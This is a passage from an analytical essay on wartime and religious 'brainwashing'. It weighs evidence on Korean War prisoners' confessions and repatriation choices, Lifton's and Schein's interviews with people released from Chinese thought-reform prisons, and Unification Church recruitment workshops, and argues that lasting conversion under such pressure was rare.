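They predicted that a prisoner whose condition became truly extreme, and who survived, probably could not resist indefinitely. But they disliked the saying that every man has his breaking point, because it implies a fixed limit. Good health and accurate knowledge of what to expect can both help a man hold out, at least for a while. The saying also implies that a man either breaks or doesn't, and the airmen's behaviour was rarely that simple.

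### Between resistance and compliance

People often asked Biderman how many men had confessed and how many had resisted. He answered with a rough scale of the things a prisoner might do:

| Part of the scale | Examples |
|---|---|
| Complete resistance | Refuses to discuss the charge, or ridicules it |
| Defensive resistance | Denies the charge, or writes statements to prove his innocence |
| Defensive compliance | Admits he might have done it unwittingly; writes a confession but won't sign it; fills it with obvious contradictions; confesses and then retracts |
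| Active compliance | Does everything the interrogator explicitly asks, and pretends to feel guilty |
| Complete compliance | Believes he is guilty, and identifies himself fully with his captors |

Airmen resisted completely only early on, or when the attempt to get a confession was brief, clumsy or cut short. Whenever interrogators kept up intensive pressure, the man ended up somewhere between complete resistance and the opposite extreme. Nobody reached that extreme, which Biderman included only as a theoretical possibility.

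He wrote that one could truthfully say all these men resisted or all of them complied, depending on where one draws the line. The official counts have the same problem. A man who wrote out a confession but refused to sign it was presumably counted as one of the 40 who held out, while a man who signed one full of deliberate contradictions was counted as a confessor, although the two had done much the same thing.

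Biderman also judged that resistance was the main element in almost every case. He worked for the Air Force and plainly admired these men, so that judgement may be generous. His finding that none of the airmen became real believers is harder to dismiss, because the Air Force was studying them closely after their return and even a few believers would have alarmed it.

People who have not been broken can also sign false statements without believing them. In 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the Pueblo, and beat its captain to make him sign a confession. He signed, and later said that his crew's lives were worth more than his signature on "obvious lies and propaganda". The US government then signed an admission of espionage to get the crew back, after announcing that it did not accept the document's contents.

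### What 118 men can show

If none of about 118 men fully converted, the true conversion rate could still be above zero. Under the statistical rule of three, when something has happened to none of n people, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n, which here is about 2.5%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

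If the pressure converted 1% of men, there would be a 31% chance of finding no converts among 118, so a rate of 1% fits the evidence quite well. That chance falls to 5% if the conversion rate is 2.5%, and to about 0.2% if the rate is 5%.

The limit of 2.5% applies to the treatment these men got, which for most of them was fairly light. Biderman says only a few airmen met an all-out attempt to turn them into repentant criminals. The Chinese had too few trained interrogators, and many prisoners went home too soon. The U.S. Marine Corps records one such prisoner, Captain Ezell, the last of its airmen whom the Communists shot down and captured. His captors accused him of germ warfare, beat him and denied him medical care, but a few days after the armistice they moved him to the Yalu to await his return.

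None of the few men who got the full treatment became the ideal penitent either, but Biderman doesn't say how many they were. The same reasoning puts the upper limit on the conversion rate at about 14% if there were 20 of them, or about 26% if there were 10. So we can't rule out that an all-out effort would convert one man in ten.

The evidence counts against the claim that such methods convert nearly anyone. If the full treatment converted even half of those who received it, the chance of no converts among five men would be about 3%.

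These calculations also assume that the interviewers would have recognised a convert and that the men's outcomes were independent, although many of the men probably faced the same interrogators. Deaths are likely to bias these results less than the Army's. The committee counted 263 captured Air Force men, so if the two totals cover the same people, about 11% did not come back, far below the death rate for American prisoners as a whole.

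Biderman also found that the interrogators' first attempts were mostly inept, but that "their success tripled with experience". He gives no starting rate and doesn't define success, so this could mean a rise from 5% to 15% or from 20% to 60%. Experience may not explain all of the increase, since later interrogators may also have had more time or stronger orders. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the early failures that American officers couldn't be made to confess, because a low success rate may only mean that the people applying the pressure are inexperienced.

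The interrogators' improvement seems to have gone into getting more compliance. Even when they were three times as successful, no one believed his own confession. Interrogators with more practice might have converted prisoners, but Biderman thought that even at their best the Chinese did about as well as equally skilled and persistent interrogators elsewhere.

To count as a full convert, though, an airman had to believe he had committed a crime that he remembered not committing, which is unusually hard to make anyone believe. Persuading him that the war was a mistake would have been much easier, and we can't infer from the absence of full converts how often that happened.

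## Prisoners who changed sides in larger numbers

Nearly all the American survivors went home from Korea, but two thirds of the Chinese prisoners held by the other side refused to go back to China. By June 1954, 14,342 of them were in Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had fled after the Communists won the Chinese Civil War. Another 7,110 had returned to China, and 12 had chosen neutral countries. These figures come from *To Return Home or "Return to Taiwan"* (2011) by the historian David Cheng Chang, who used archives in the United States and Taiwan and interviewed surviving prisoners. They add up to about 400 more men than the 21,074 Chinese captives counted by Kim (2026) in *The exchange of prisoners of war as a site of ideological confrontation*. The share who went to Taiwan is 67% using Chang's total and 68% using Kim's, compared with 0.5% for the equivalent American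 group.

Prisoners in the United Nations camps refused to go home at about 140 times the rate of prisoners in the camps on the Yalu. If refusal showed that a prisoner had been converted, the United Nations camps would have been that much more effective. The Nationalist foreign minister came close to treating refusal as a sign of conversion when he told the United Nations in 1954 that the prisoners' choice was the strongest proof that the Chinese people rejected Communism. He rounded the share who refused up to 80%.

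The prisoners had a choice only because the United States insisted on one. The Geneva Convention of 1949 called for the prompt return of all prisoners, but in January 1952 the American negotiators proposed that each man decide for himself. Kim thinks they did so mainly to win an ideological victory. Chang, in *The Hijacked War*, says the dispute prolonged the war by fifteen months.

### Former Nationalist soldiers

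One common explanation is that these men had never been Communists. The Communists had taken many Nationalist soldiers into their army during the civil war and then sent them to Korea. According to Kim, the Americans believed that 50–70% of the Chinese prisoners were former members of Chiang's party who had surrendered hoping to reach Taiwan.

Many of the prisoners had served in Chiang's Nationalist forces, including 66.7% of those who went to Taiwan. But an American official obtained figures on 3,200 of the men who wanted to return to China, and 59.3% of them had served too. If that percentage holds for everyone who returned, about 69% of the former Nationalist soldiers refused to go back, compared with about 62% of the other prisoners. Past service made some difference, but most of the men who had never fought for Chiang also refused.

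Few of them can have been homesick for Taiwan either. Only three of the Chinese prisoners were Taiwanese, and one of those chose China.

But army service is a crude measure of allegiance. Chang found that the prisoners who led the resistance to repatriation usually had strong political views before their capture. Many had been junior Nationalist officers or party workers, or came from families that the Communists had persecuted during land reform. One poor man from Zhejiang had turned against the Communists because they executed so many people. Former prisoners who returned to China later estimated that at least 3,000 prisoners, about 15% of the total, were committed anti-Communists.

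### Who ran the compounds

The United Nations side held most of the Chinese prisoners on Koje Island, off the south coast of Korea. About 16,000 of them lived in two large compounds, 72 and 86. By October 1951 anti-Communist prisoners firmly controlled both. The American authorities relied on them to keep the Communists in check, and the Communist officers were slow to organise because they were trying to hide their rank from interrogators.

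The new leaders had learned from going through thought reform themselves. They held lectures and small discussion groups, made everyone take part, and had prisoners watch one another. In the ordinary soldiers' tents of Compound 72, a man could talk only to the people he lived with. Leaders also forced prisoners to sign petitions in blood and to be tattooed with anti-Communist slogans.

They had a practical reason for wanting so many followers. The United Nations side never promised not to send them back, and from early 1952 its policy was to keep only those who would violently resist going. It might have traded away a few hundred determined men for an armistice, but forcing thousands onto trucks would have been much harder.

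The Americans also ran a re-education programme that promoted Western democracy. It was supposed to be voluntary, though Kim says that practice varied from camp to camp. Other prisoners saw attending as a sign that a man would refuse to go home, which could put him in danger if he lived among Communists. About 20 teachers arrived from Taiwan in November 1951 to work in the programme. They can't have put the anti-Communists in power, because the anti-Communists already controlled the big compounds by then, but they did carry messages between the leaders and Taiwan. The programme clearly helped the anti-Communists, but it is much harder to tell whether its lectures changed many minds.

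Communist China claimed that Nationalist agents had entered the camps disguised as prisoners. Chang located the interrogation records of all the main anti-Communist leaders, which show where and when each man was captured. He found no evidence that any prisoners had been planted.

### The screening of April 1952

In April 1952 the United Nations command asked the prisoners one by one whether they would go home. It wanted most of them to agree, because one of its officers had just led the other side to expect about 116,000 of the 132,000 Korean and Chinese prisoners back. Loudspeakers warned the men that if they refused, they might never see their families again, might stay on the island for many months, and had no guarantee of where they would be sent. Interviewers then asked each man up to seven questions and stopped as soon as he agreed to return.

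The procedure favoured going home, but in the first four days 14,126 of the 17,593 Chinese prisoners interviewed, or 80%, refused. The results differed enormously between compounds. These are Chang's figures, some of them approximate:

| Where the men were held | Who was in control | Number of men | Share who refused to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound 72 | Anti-Communists | 7,000 | 94% |
| Compound 86 | Anti-Communists | 8,600 | 87% |
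| Compound 70 | Neither side | 1,400 | 13% |
| Compound 71 | Communists | 254 | 0% |
| Pusan hospital | Communists | 1,832 | 29% |

Nobody assigned men to compounds at random, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. Compound 71 was small and new, and probably held unusually many committed Communists. Compound 70 is more informative because neither faction had full control there. The head of its prisoner guards suddenly announced that he was going home, and 87% of the men chose to go too. It seems unlikely that so many had independently reached the same decision.

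In Compound 72 the leaders used force the night before the prisoners chose where to go. They told anyone who wanted to return to the mainland to step forward. Cai Pingsheng did, and guards beat him and 47 others. A former classmate cut the tattooed words "Anti-Red" out of his forearm and urged him to change his mind. Cai still chose China the next morning. He later said he hadn't known or cared much about Communism and had just wanted to see his parents. An American officer found three other men dead on a rubbish heap. American guards could hear the screams from outside the wire, but the camp authorities did not intervene.

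Two Chinese-American interpreters told the chief American negotiator that most men in these compounds had been too frightened to say what they wanted, and had answered every question with "Taiwan". They guessed that if the leaders were removed and the men re-educated for a time, the share wanting to go home would rise from 15% to 85%. Before the screening, an American embassy official had guessed that no more than 25% would go to Taiwan if they could choose freely.

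Both numbers are guesses, but the Pusan hospital result makes them more believable. Patients there were under pressure to return to China, and 29% still refused. Anti-Communist leaders can't have frightened them into refusing on the day, although some may have come from compounds run by such leaders.

### Fear of going home

The prisoners had another chance to change their minds after the armistice. In September 1953 the United Nations command handed 14,704 Chinese prisoners to Indian troops, and representatives from China had 90 days to persuade them to come home. The prisoners' leaders obstructed the process, and only about 15% of the men had an interview. Of these roughly 2,200 men, 136 (about 6%) chose to return to China. Others escaped from the compounds and asked to go back, some on the last day. In all, 440 men changed their minds, 3% of those handed over.

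This looks like good evidence that most of the refusals were sincere. A man being interviewed could leave his leaders behind for good by choosing China, but 94% did not. But the Indian commander, General Thimayya, thought that most of the men feared going home rather than Communism as such, and that they had learned this fear in the camps.

The prisoners had good reason to fear returning, whoever had taught them that fear. Before the screening, the Chinese and North Korean commanders had broadcast a promise not to hold tattoos or petitions against anyone who returned. But the men who went back to China faced a year of investigation, and nearly all suffered stigma and persecution afterwards. At his screening, an American officer warned Gao Jie, an interpreter in the camps, that the Communists would kill him for that work. Gao told the officer not to worry. He survived, but the Communists persecuted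 him for 26 years.

A tattooed slogan put pressure on a prisoner long after he got it, because it made going home more dangerous whatever he believed. A man whose leaders had tattooed him by force in 1951 might therefore refuse repatriation quite freely in 1953.

On this evidence, perhaps 15–25% of the Chinese prisoners would have refused to go home no matter who led their compound, mostly because of what they had been or seen before capture. That leaves another 40–50% of all the prisoners who refused because of threats, fear of punishment in China, hope of a better life, or loyalty to friends and leaders. We can't separate these motives, and a man might have had all of them. Chang concludes that fear and calculation moved most prisoners more than ideology did. Some may have come to believe what their leaders told them, but we can explain the refusals without assuming that they did.

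### What thought reform had done to them as soldiers

These men had already gone through months or years of Communist indoctrination in their own army. The evidence on what they believed before their capture is complicated, so their refusals alone do not show that the indoctrination had failed.

*Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959) draws on interviews that a research office working for the US Army held with a little over 40 Chinese prisoners in Korea. The Chinese army expected soldiers to know the Party's ideology and to use it to justify even the smallest details of their daily lives. As in the civilian study groups, the rest of the group argued with a doubter until he was convinced or decided to look convinced. One man who disputed what his instructors said about social classes spent five days locked up alone,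 then told them what they wanted to hear.

Nearly everyone conformed, and most did so without any direct punishment. Some sympathised with the Communists, which made conforming easier. But even the sympathisers usually agreed only in general terms and had private reservations. One man joined the Party and swore to give up his family for it, but silently rejected that part of the oath. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi judged that only one of the men they studied was a thoroughly dedicated Communist.

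The others conformed outwardly and disagreed in private. They volunteered first, shouted the slogans loudest and admitted their mistakes before anyone could point them out. Disaffected soldiers often worked harder than sincere ones because they were more anxious to avoid suspicion. They felt little guilt about pretending and said they had to do it. Reciting Marxist theory hardly bothered them, but confessing to personal crimes could leave them humiliated and wanting revenge. The project's earlier research had found no relation between how well a man adapted to the system and how loyal he was to it.

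Some men moved from one group to the other. Several had believed in the Communists at first but stopped when the Party executed their parents or broke a promise. Their behaviour changed very little, so an officer watching them would probably not have noticed.

The sample leaves out people at both extremes. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi point out that the most stubborn resisters had probably been executed or sent to labour camps, and that the most devoted Communists would have died rather than surrender. The men were also talking to Americans while in captivity, so they had a motive to say they had only been pretending.

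Even with those reservations, the interviews help explain what happened on Koje. These soldiers had survived by working out what the people in power wanted to hear and saying it, and in Compound 72 those people were anti-Communists. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi advised the Army that encouraging anti-Communist groups among future prisoners would help any programme to indoctrinate them, because Chinese troops responded so readily to organised control.

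### What a refusal measures

Prisoners changed sides long before anyone spoke of brainwashing. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War notes that in the American Civil War about 3,170 Union prisoners joined the Southern forces, and about 5,452 Southern prisoners joined the Union army. The committee does not say how many prisoners each side held, but historians usually put the number at around 200,000 a side, which would give rates of about 1.6% for Union prisoners and 2.7% for Southern ones.

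Those rates are rough, but they are three to five times the American rate in Korea, and these men agreed to serve in the enemy's army, which goes further than refusing to go home. Some may have sincerely changed their views, and others may never have cared much for the side that first enlisted them. Joining up was also a way out of a Civil War prison, where a great many men died. We can't tell from the number who enlisted which of these reasons mattered most.

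The Chinese figures have the same weakness. A prisoner who did not like Chiang but had a slogan on his arm could sensibly choose Taiwan, so the 67% refusal rate does not show brainwashing.

A low refusal rate can also mislead, because a convert may still go home. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the American survivors had become a sincere Communist, and that one in twenty of these converts would leave his family and country for good. Then 0.5% of the survivors would have refused to go home, the same share that actually did. The evidence that far fewer converted comes from interviews with the returning men, not from this rate.

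## Thought reform of civilians in China

Researchers questioned Western civilians released from Chinese prisons in the 1950s at length about what they had come to believe and what became of those beliefs. These interviews are better evidence of belief than a prisoner's choice of where to live after a war. The civilians had also lived under closer control than the soldiers captured in Korea. Most shared small cells for one to five years with Chinese prisoners who hoped to earn their own release by reforming them.

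These Westerners had stayed after the Communists took power in 1949, out of missionary duty or for business, scholarship or adventure. The police arrested most of them in 1951, during the Korean War and a national campaign against "counterrevolutionaries", and used flimsy or invented evidence to accuse them of spying.

### Whom Lifton and Schein interviewed

Lifton reached Hong Kong in January 1954, planning a brief stop on his way home from service as an Air Force psychiatrist. Diplomats and scholars there told him about missionaries who had crossed the border no longer sure what they believed, and he stayed for seventeen months. He interviewed 40 people, including 25 Westerners who had been held in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese, mostly refugee intellectuals. Only five of the Westerners were American. Thirteen were missionaries, twelve of them Catholic priests.

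Local newspapers announced each Westerner's arrival, and Lifton then got an introduction through someone the person trusted. He usually spent fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner, often starting within days of their release, and visited many again in Europe and America three or four years later. Most of the Chinese he interviewed had already been in Hong Kong for a few years. They tended to give him anti-Communist clichés at first, and described more mixed feelings only after weeks or months.

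Schein and colleagues interviewed their fifteen Americans much later, which made it easier to see what had lasted but also gave the Americans time to reconstruct what they had felt in prison. Lifton noticed such reconstructions on his return visits.

### Dr. Vincent's three and a half years

One of Lifton's subjects, whom he calls Dr. Charles Vincent, was a French doctor who had practised in China for twenty years. Five men with revolvers arrested him on a street in Shanghai and took him to a cell, eight feet by twelve, where eight Chinese prisoners were waiting. They sat him in the middle and shouted at him for hours to confess. The prisoners called this a "struggle", and its official purpose was to help him. An interrogator then questioned him through the night. He told Vincent that the government never arrested an innocent man, but he didn't tell him what he was accused of.

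When Vincent kept denying that he was a spy, the interrogator had his hands cuffed behind his back and his ankles chained. He had to eat from a bowl with his mouth and depend on his cellmates to open his trousers. They told him the chains were his own fault, because he could get rid of them by being sincere. By his account, he did not sleep for eight days and nights. He invented an American spy ring, but the interrogator rejected the story because the details were inconsistent. So Vincent began to recount every conversation he could remember from his twenty years in China.

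Vincent had once told an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery. His captors treated this as espionage because the "people's standpoint" made no distinction between news and intelligence. The charge served them better than a made-up crime because Vincent, unlike the captured airmen in Korea, only had to accept a new description of things he had really done.

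After about two months, the officials took off Vincent's chains, said they regretted his difficulties and promised to treat him leniently if he reformed. He now spent ten to sixteen hours a day in group study. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist text, each of the others gave an opinion, and the group corrected any they considered wrong. The others treated silence as resistance, so Vincent had to keep producing "wrong thoughts" for them to correct. He once asked why China had not confiscated all capitalist property, as the Soviet Union had, and they argued with him until he accepted the Chinese policy.

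At first the prisoner only told his captors what they wanted to hear. Over the following months he began to judge himself in their terms, though he told Lifton this was "a special kind of belief", which he accepted partly to avoid trouble. His confession grew shorter and more plausible each time he revised it. By his third year he was skilled at criticising other prisoners and was giving medical classes. He then recorded himself reading his confession aloud, received a sentence equal to the time he had served, and left by ship for Hong Kong.

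### A course at a revolutionary university

Chinese intellectuals usually went through thought reform without being chained or beaten. Some volunteered, expecting it to help their careers. Another of Lifton's subjects, Mr. Hu, took a course of about six months at a revolutionary university, one of the colleges where the new government retrained educated people.

Students there lived and studied in groups of about ten. The first weeks were friendly and full of enthusiasm. The groups then moved from political theory to each member's faults, and a student who held back met growing criticism from people he ate and slept beside. At the end of the course, each student wrote a long history of his life and thoughts, in which he had to denounce his father both as a man and as a member of the exploiting classes. Respect for parents was close to sacred in Chinese tradition, so the denunciation was often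 the most painful part. Hu finished the course and later left for Hong Kong.

The group's disapproval could hurt even those who got away. A young woman who had faced her fellow students' hatred at a university in Peking was still shaken when Lifton met her, and wondered whether she had been selfish to leave.

### Unfreezing, changing and refreezing

Schein's explanation of such pressure starts from the idea that many forces hold a belief in place. A prisoner may want to confess so that the pain will stop or his cellmates will accept him. He may also want to refuse because the confession would be a lie, or because he would despise himself for giving in. The captors can add to his reasons for confessing or weaken his reasons for refusing.

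In the first stage, **unfreezing**, the captors put pressure on the prisoner until he feels a need to change but doesn't yet know how. They cut him off from anyone who shares his opinions, call him by a number, and make him ask permission for trivial acts. They also make him feel guilty. Some prisoners who only pretended to reform felt guilty about deceiving their cellmates, which gave them another reason to change.

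In the second stage, **changing**, the prisoner looks for a way out by taking a cellmate or an interrogator as a model and learning to judge events as that person does. As a result, the most influenced prisoners tended to describe prison life as quite comfortable, because they now compared it with older Chinese prisons instead of with life at home.

**Refreezing** is the stage in which the new belief becomes stable. The belief has to fit the rest of the person's character, and people who matter to him have to support it. Schein and colleagues thought that some of their subjects had changed without refreezing. These people still alternated between seeing prison as a valuable experience and seeing it as a horror. Schein expected the friends they made at home to determine which view lasted.

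Cellmates seem to have mattered more than physical hardship. In one Shanghai prison, the authorities put strangers together in pairs and forbade them to speak. They whispered anyway, and many pairs discovered that they both hated the authorities, which made it easier to resist. In Peking, the authorities required cellmates to talk and made everyone's progress depend on the least reformed person in the cell. Most of the strongly influenced Americans came from prisons in or near Peking, which were also physically more comfortable than most. Schein and colleagues recognised that the comparison can't isolate the effect of cellmates, because those prisons also had more skilled staff.

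Prisoners also differed in how open they were to influence. Those aged about 25 to 35 changed most, and prisoners who knew enough Chinese to understand the insults were easier to influence. Someone who had seen the Communists commit a single act of brutality might never trust them again. Soldiers arrested one medical missionary, claiming that his staplers were telegraph keys, and after that nothing in prison could persuade him to take Communists seriously.

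The three stages are a useful description, but they explain less than they seem to. Schein and colleagues offered their conclusions as hypotheses, based on a few cases whose outcomes they already knew. Whether a belief lasted or faded, we can account for it afterwards by saying that it had or hadn't refrozen. To test the model, researchers would have to measure, before a prisoner's release, how well a new belief fitted his character and friendships, and then predict whether he would keep it.

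### Lifton's eight features

Lifton was more interested in the setting than in the sequence. He described eight features of what he called totalism, an environment organised around a doctrine that claims to be complete and beyond question. In a later preface he wrote that he had meant these features as a way to judge any environment, and both opponents and leaders of sects later studied them. The examples here come from Vincent's imprisonment.

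| Feature | Intended effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Keeps out other views, so that a person cannot check what he hears | Cellmates wrote down what he said and did and passed it to the authorities |
| Mystical manipulation | Makes planned events seem spontaneous and part of a higher purpose | Special "movements" gave the prison the mood of a moral crusade |
| Demand for purity | Sets a standard no one can meet, which produces guilt and shame | Drinking too much water was "draining the blood of the people" |
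| Cult of confession | Removes privacy and makes self-accusation a habit | He added to his crimes to show that he was making progress |
| Sacred science | Puts the doctrine beyond argument by treating it as both moral and scientific truth | Marx's theory of history showed that imperialism was bound to fall |
| Loading the language | Replaces thought with stock phrases | Taking up too much room in bed was "imperialistic expansion" |
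| Doctrine over person | Makes a person distrust his own experience when it conflicts with the doctrine | Twenty years of treating patients became a cover for spying |
| Dispensing of existence | Ties the right to live, or to count as a person, to accepting the doctrine | He heard of men shot because "they resisted" |

The features reinforce one another. For example, milieu control prevents a prisoner who doubts his own memory from checking it with anyone else. But we can't infer from a long list of features how often a setting changes people for good. Vincent's prison had all eight, but he was not a Communist when he left Hong Kong.

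### How many came out sympathetic

Lifton sorted the 25 Westerners he studied by how they presented themselves after their release. Fifteen, including Vincent, were openly confused, eight denounced the whole experience, and two (8%) still spoke as converts.

The sample may have missed some converts. Two others who arrived in Hong Kong praising their captors met Lifton briefly but would not discuss their experiences with an American psychiatrist. Counting them as converts gives 4 out of 27, or 15%. One of them repeated stock phrases so anxiously that Lifton suspected he had doubts, and later events supported this.

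The eight resisters had often found ways to take part in the discussions without accepting their message. Bishop Barker, an elderly Belgian, silently translated the sessions into Catholic terms, putting God in place of the state and his own parishioners in place of "the people". He could then admit to faults sincerely, because he meant his faults before God. Even so, Lifton found that the resisters' inner resistance was less complete than it looked.

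One of the two converts was Jane Darrow, a Canadian teacher whose missionary parents had raised her in China. After more than four years in prison, she told reporters that the Communists had been right to arrest her. She had at first pretended to be reformed, but pretending made her feel dishonest, so she tried to reform in earnest. She could never fully believe that she had been a spy. Three months after her release, she had doubts about much of the rest and predicted that she would go back to being a "left-wing liberal".

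The other was a Jesuit, Father Simon, whom Lifton met three and a half years after Simon's release. Lifton counted him as the only lasting convert among the 25 (4%). Even if the 25 had been a random sample, one convert would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%.

A similar calculation isn't possible for the American study, because Schein and colleagues did not choose their fifteen subjects to be typical. They report that almost everyone released from the mainland had made some kind of confession, though many had done so without changing their minds. They give no exact numbers for those who came home sympathetic, but describe two groups as "very small": people whose new beliefs faded within a year, and people who still held some of them at the later interviews.

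### Why the beliefs faded

Vincent's first weeks in Hong Kong show how quickly his beliefs could change depending on whom he was with. One evening he dined with a Chinese merchant whom he took for a Communist sympathiser, and admitted all his crimes. The next morning he wrote to his wife that he had committed none. He told Lifton, "When I feel safe I am on one side", and said that when he didn't feel safe he jumped to the other.

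He wasn't simply lying to one of them. Richard Ofshe, an American sociologist, calls this kind of change situationally adaptive in the encyclopedia article *Extreme Influence*. A prisoner first has to talk and act like a believer. People tend to adjust their attitudes to match what they do, especially when no one seems to be forcing them at that moment. The prisoner also can't find out whether anyone shares his doubts, because his cellmates must report any he voices. If everyone he meets appears to believe, his doubts begin to look like a personal failing.

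Once released, a prisoner can voice his doubts and check what he was taught. Vincent had read in prison that the Soviet Union had plenty of food, but in Hong Kong he heard that China was rationing meat because so much was going to the Soviet Union. He had also been taught that France was more or less an American colony, and then he saw a new French steamer in the harbour. Darrow's views shifted depending on which of two friends she was talking to. One was an older woman who listened patiently and sometimes pointed out Communist inconsistencies. The other was a former prisoner who still defended his captors, and after seeing him Darrow felt guilty for having doubts.

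Ofshe takes this inner conflict as evidence that the beliefs had been more than an act, because someone who had only been pretending could have dropped them at the border without much trouble. That argument is a good one in cases like Vincent's and Darrow's. But Lifton notes that Americans in particular faced great pressure at home to give up their new views, so some may have learned to keep quiet about them.

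Some effects of thought reform lasted, but they did not make anyone a Communist. Father Vechten, a Dutch priest, was more hostile to Communism four years later than he had been before prison, but colleagues found him too preoccupied with guilt. Mr. Kallmann, a German merchant, started evening sessions of criticism and self-criticism at home, hoping to teach his family democracy. In one, a child confessed to staying on the toilet to avoid drying the dishes. The children all eventually stopped attending because they had too much homework.

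### Ofshe on training people for roles

Ofshe accepts that extreme influence exists. He groups thought reform with police interrogations that get innocent suspects to confess, and with therapies in which patients mistake fantasies for recovered memories of abuse. Yet he judges thought reform programmes "abject failures" if their purpose was to change beliefs permanently. He thinks lasting change was rare and probably depended on a person's long-standing traits as well as the methods.

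He suggests seeing the programmes as training for a role. Successful trainees can describe their past in the approved way, reason within the ideology and take orders without much visible resistance. They may come to believe in the ideology as a result of behaving this way, but the organisation can use them either way. It has to keep watching and rewarding them, though, because the effect wears off when the control stops. On this view, a programme could be very good at getting people to live as Communists in Peking even if few of them would still be Communists in Paris.

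The prison cases fit Ofshe's account well. By the end, Vincent was a competent member of the prison community, and his habits of thought began to break down within days of leaving it. But Ofshe infers the purpose of the training from its results. Chinese officials said they wanted to create "new men", and Mao compared the process to an operation for appendicitis, which is meant to cure the patient. Most of the Westerners were also about to be expelled from the country, so it is hard to see what role they were being trained for other than model prisoner.

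It is also unclear how much the training added, because no one compared its graduates with similar people who faced the same threats and rewards but had no study groups or confessions. Fear may have influenced the graduates as much as the lessons did, as it seems to have influenced many of the Chinese soldiers captured in Korea.

### The converts who stayed in China

Both studies could reach only people who had left China. For the Westerners this is a fairly small problem, because the government expelled prisoners whether or not they had reformed. Darrow considered trying to stay but went home for the sake of her parents and a close friend. Anyone who did stay, or who died in prison, is missing from the counts.

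The Westerners who were released were also unusual in having chosen to make their lives in China, and many had missionary ties that made them prone to guilt. Lifton thought this helped to explain the conversions, which he regarded as cultural as well as political. Darrow felt guilty about living as a privileged foreigner among poor Chinese, and her captors could build on that guilt. People with no attachment to China might have changed even less.

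The Chinese sample is far more misleading. Lifton says his fifteen subjects had often left because they disliked thought reform, and many of them now depended on jobs in publishing or on charity in a British colony. Suppose the revolutionary universities had permanently converted half of their students, and everyone who later fled came from the other half. Interviewers in Hong Kong would then find no converts, just as they would if the courses had converted nobody. The fifteen cases show that a person could go through thought reform and still reject it, but not how many did.

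Lifton's impression was that most Chinese intellectuals neither converted nor resisted, but adapted as well as they could. That is plausible, but he was judging from outside the country. Counting the people who stayed would not settle the question either, since many who wanted to leave could not do so safely.

The idea of situational belief is also hard to apply to graduates of the revolutionary universities. We know that Vincent's beliefs depended on the prison because he left it. A graduate went on to a job, a study group and a newspaper that all supported what he had learned. His belief might have faded within a month in Hong Kong, but if he never went there, he could have held it sincerely for decades.

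## The Unification Church workshops

Lifton and Schein could interview only people who had left China, so they couldn't work out how often thought reform changed people permanently. The results of recruitment workshops run by the Unification Church, a new religious movement from Korea, are much easier to measure. Around 1979, researchers in Britain and the United States followed everyone who attended certain workshops, including those who went home after two days and had nothing more to do with the Church. Because the guests could leave, these studies also provide the best figures on what intense social pressure achieves without imprisonment.

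Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954. It remained very small in the West until he moved to the United States in the early 1970s and toured the country giving speeches. According to Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, the Church probably never had more than a few thousand Western members in the late 1970s and 1980s. Most of these members, whom the newspapers called Moonies, were young, white, middle-class and well educated.

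The workshops taught the *Divine Principle*, the Church's account of the Bible and of history, in which Adam and Eve fell through sex and Jesus died before he could marry and found a sinless family. The lectures led up to the conclusion that a new Messiah had been born in Korea between 1917 and 1930. Moon was born there in 1920, so the lecturers could leave the guests to infer that he was the Messiah.

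Full-time members gave up their careers and possessions to sell flowers or literature on the street. In *Living Divine Principle*, Barker describes working days of sixteen hours or more, without pay or holidays. Moon also chose members' spouses, who might not speak the same language.

### From the street to the 21-day workshop

Members looked for recruits by talking to strangers on shopping streets and university campuses. Some former members said they had watched for backpacks and guitar cases, which suggested that a person had no fixed plans. The students who told their stories in The Harvard Crimson's *The Road Not Taken* had typically met a recruiter during a vacation or while taking time off, and all said the recruiter had misled them.

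Someone who showed interest might get an evening of conversation or a film, and then an invitation to a two-day workshop. Workshops of seven and then 21 days followed, so a guest who completed the whole sequence spent a month with the Church. Some students instead began with lunchtime lectures on campus and went straight to a seven-day course.

At each stage, a guest only had to agree to stay a little longer. The New York Review of Books describes how a young man called Chris Edwards went to the Church's farm at Boonville, in northern California, signed up for another week, and then signed a pledge to stay for three more. Some writers at the time thought that recruits rarely decided to join, but gradually became members by putting off the decision to leave.

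### What happened at the workshops

The London workshops took place over a weekend, away from the outside world. Barker writes in *In God's Name* that the Church had "near-complete control" over the setting. Guests had very little chance to talk to one another without a member present, and a member would probably accompany them even to the bathroom. Prisoners in the Peking cells were similarly always with people who argued for the official view. But the workshop guests were not hungry or afraid, and they knew the workshop would end on Sunday.

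In the early 1980s an anthropologist spent a weekend under a false identity at Camp K, another of the Church's camps in northern California. She played volleyball, slept until half past eight, and got three meals and about two snacks a day, although she had expected to go short of food and sleep. The camp held three lectures a day, each lasting an hour or more, with cheerful songs before and after. She found the lectures dull and the doctrine ridiculous, and none of her beliefs changed.

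The attention had more effect on her. Members praised her openness and kept pointing out how much they had in common with her. When she mentioned that she liked to dance, they persuaded her to choreograph their number for the talent show, and at least a dozen people then told her how great it was. She knew this was a deliberate technique, which critics called "love-bombing", but she enjoyed it anyway. On Saturday evening each person in her group had to say what they had liked best about the day. She had liked the volleyball best, but the others had mentioned the lectures and a film, so she said she had enjoyed meeting so many nice people.

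By the end of the weekend she felt guilty about deceiving her hosts, and the things she disliked about the Church no longer seemed important. She concluded that the workshops changed people's attachments first, and that any change of belief came later, among those who stayed.

Barker also spent time at Camp K and recalls that members asked guests to recount their dreams each morning before breakfast, then told them what the dreams really meant. This was a mild version of what Lifton called milieu control and mystical manipulation, because it let the Church influence how guests interpreted even their own dreams.

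A Columbia University student had a much worse experience in 1975 at Barrytown, the Church's seminary in New York State. He had approval to study the Church as a research project, already knew its doctrine, and opposed it. After two days of a seven-day course, he was seriously doubting convictions he had held since he was thirteen, and felt close to giving in or having a breakdown. Under the rules, guests could talk freely only to an assigned "buddy", who was always a long-standing member.

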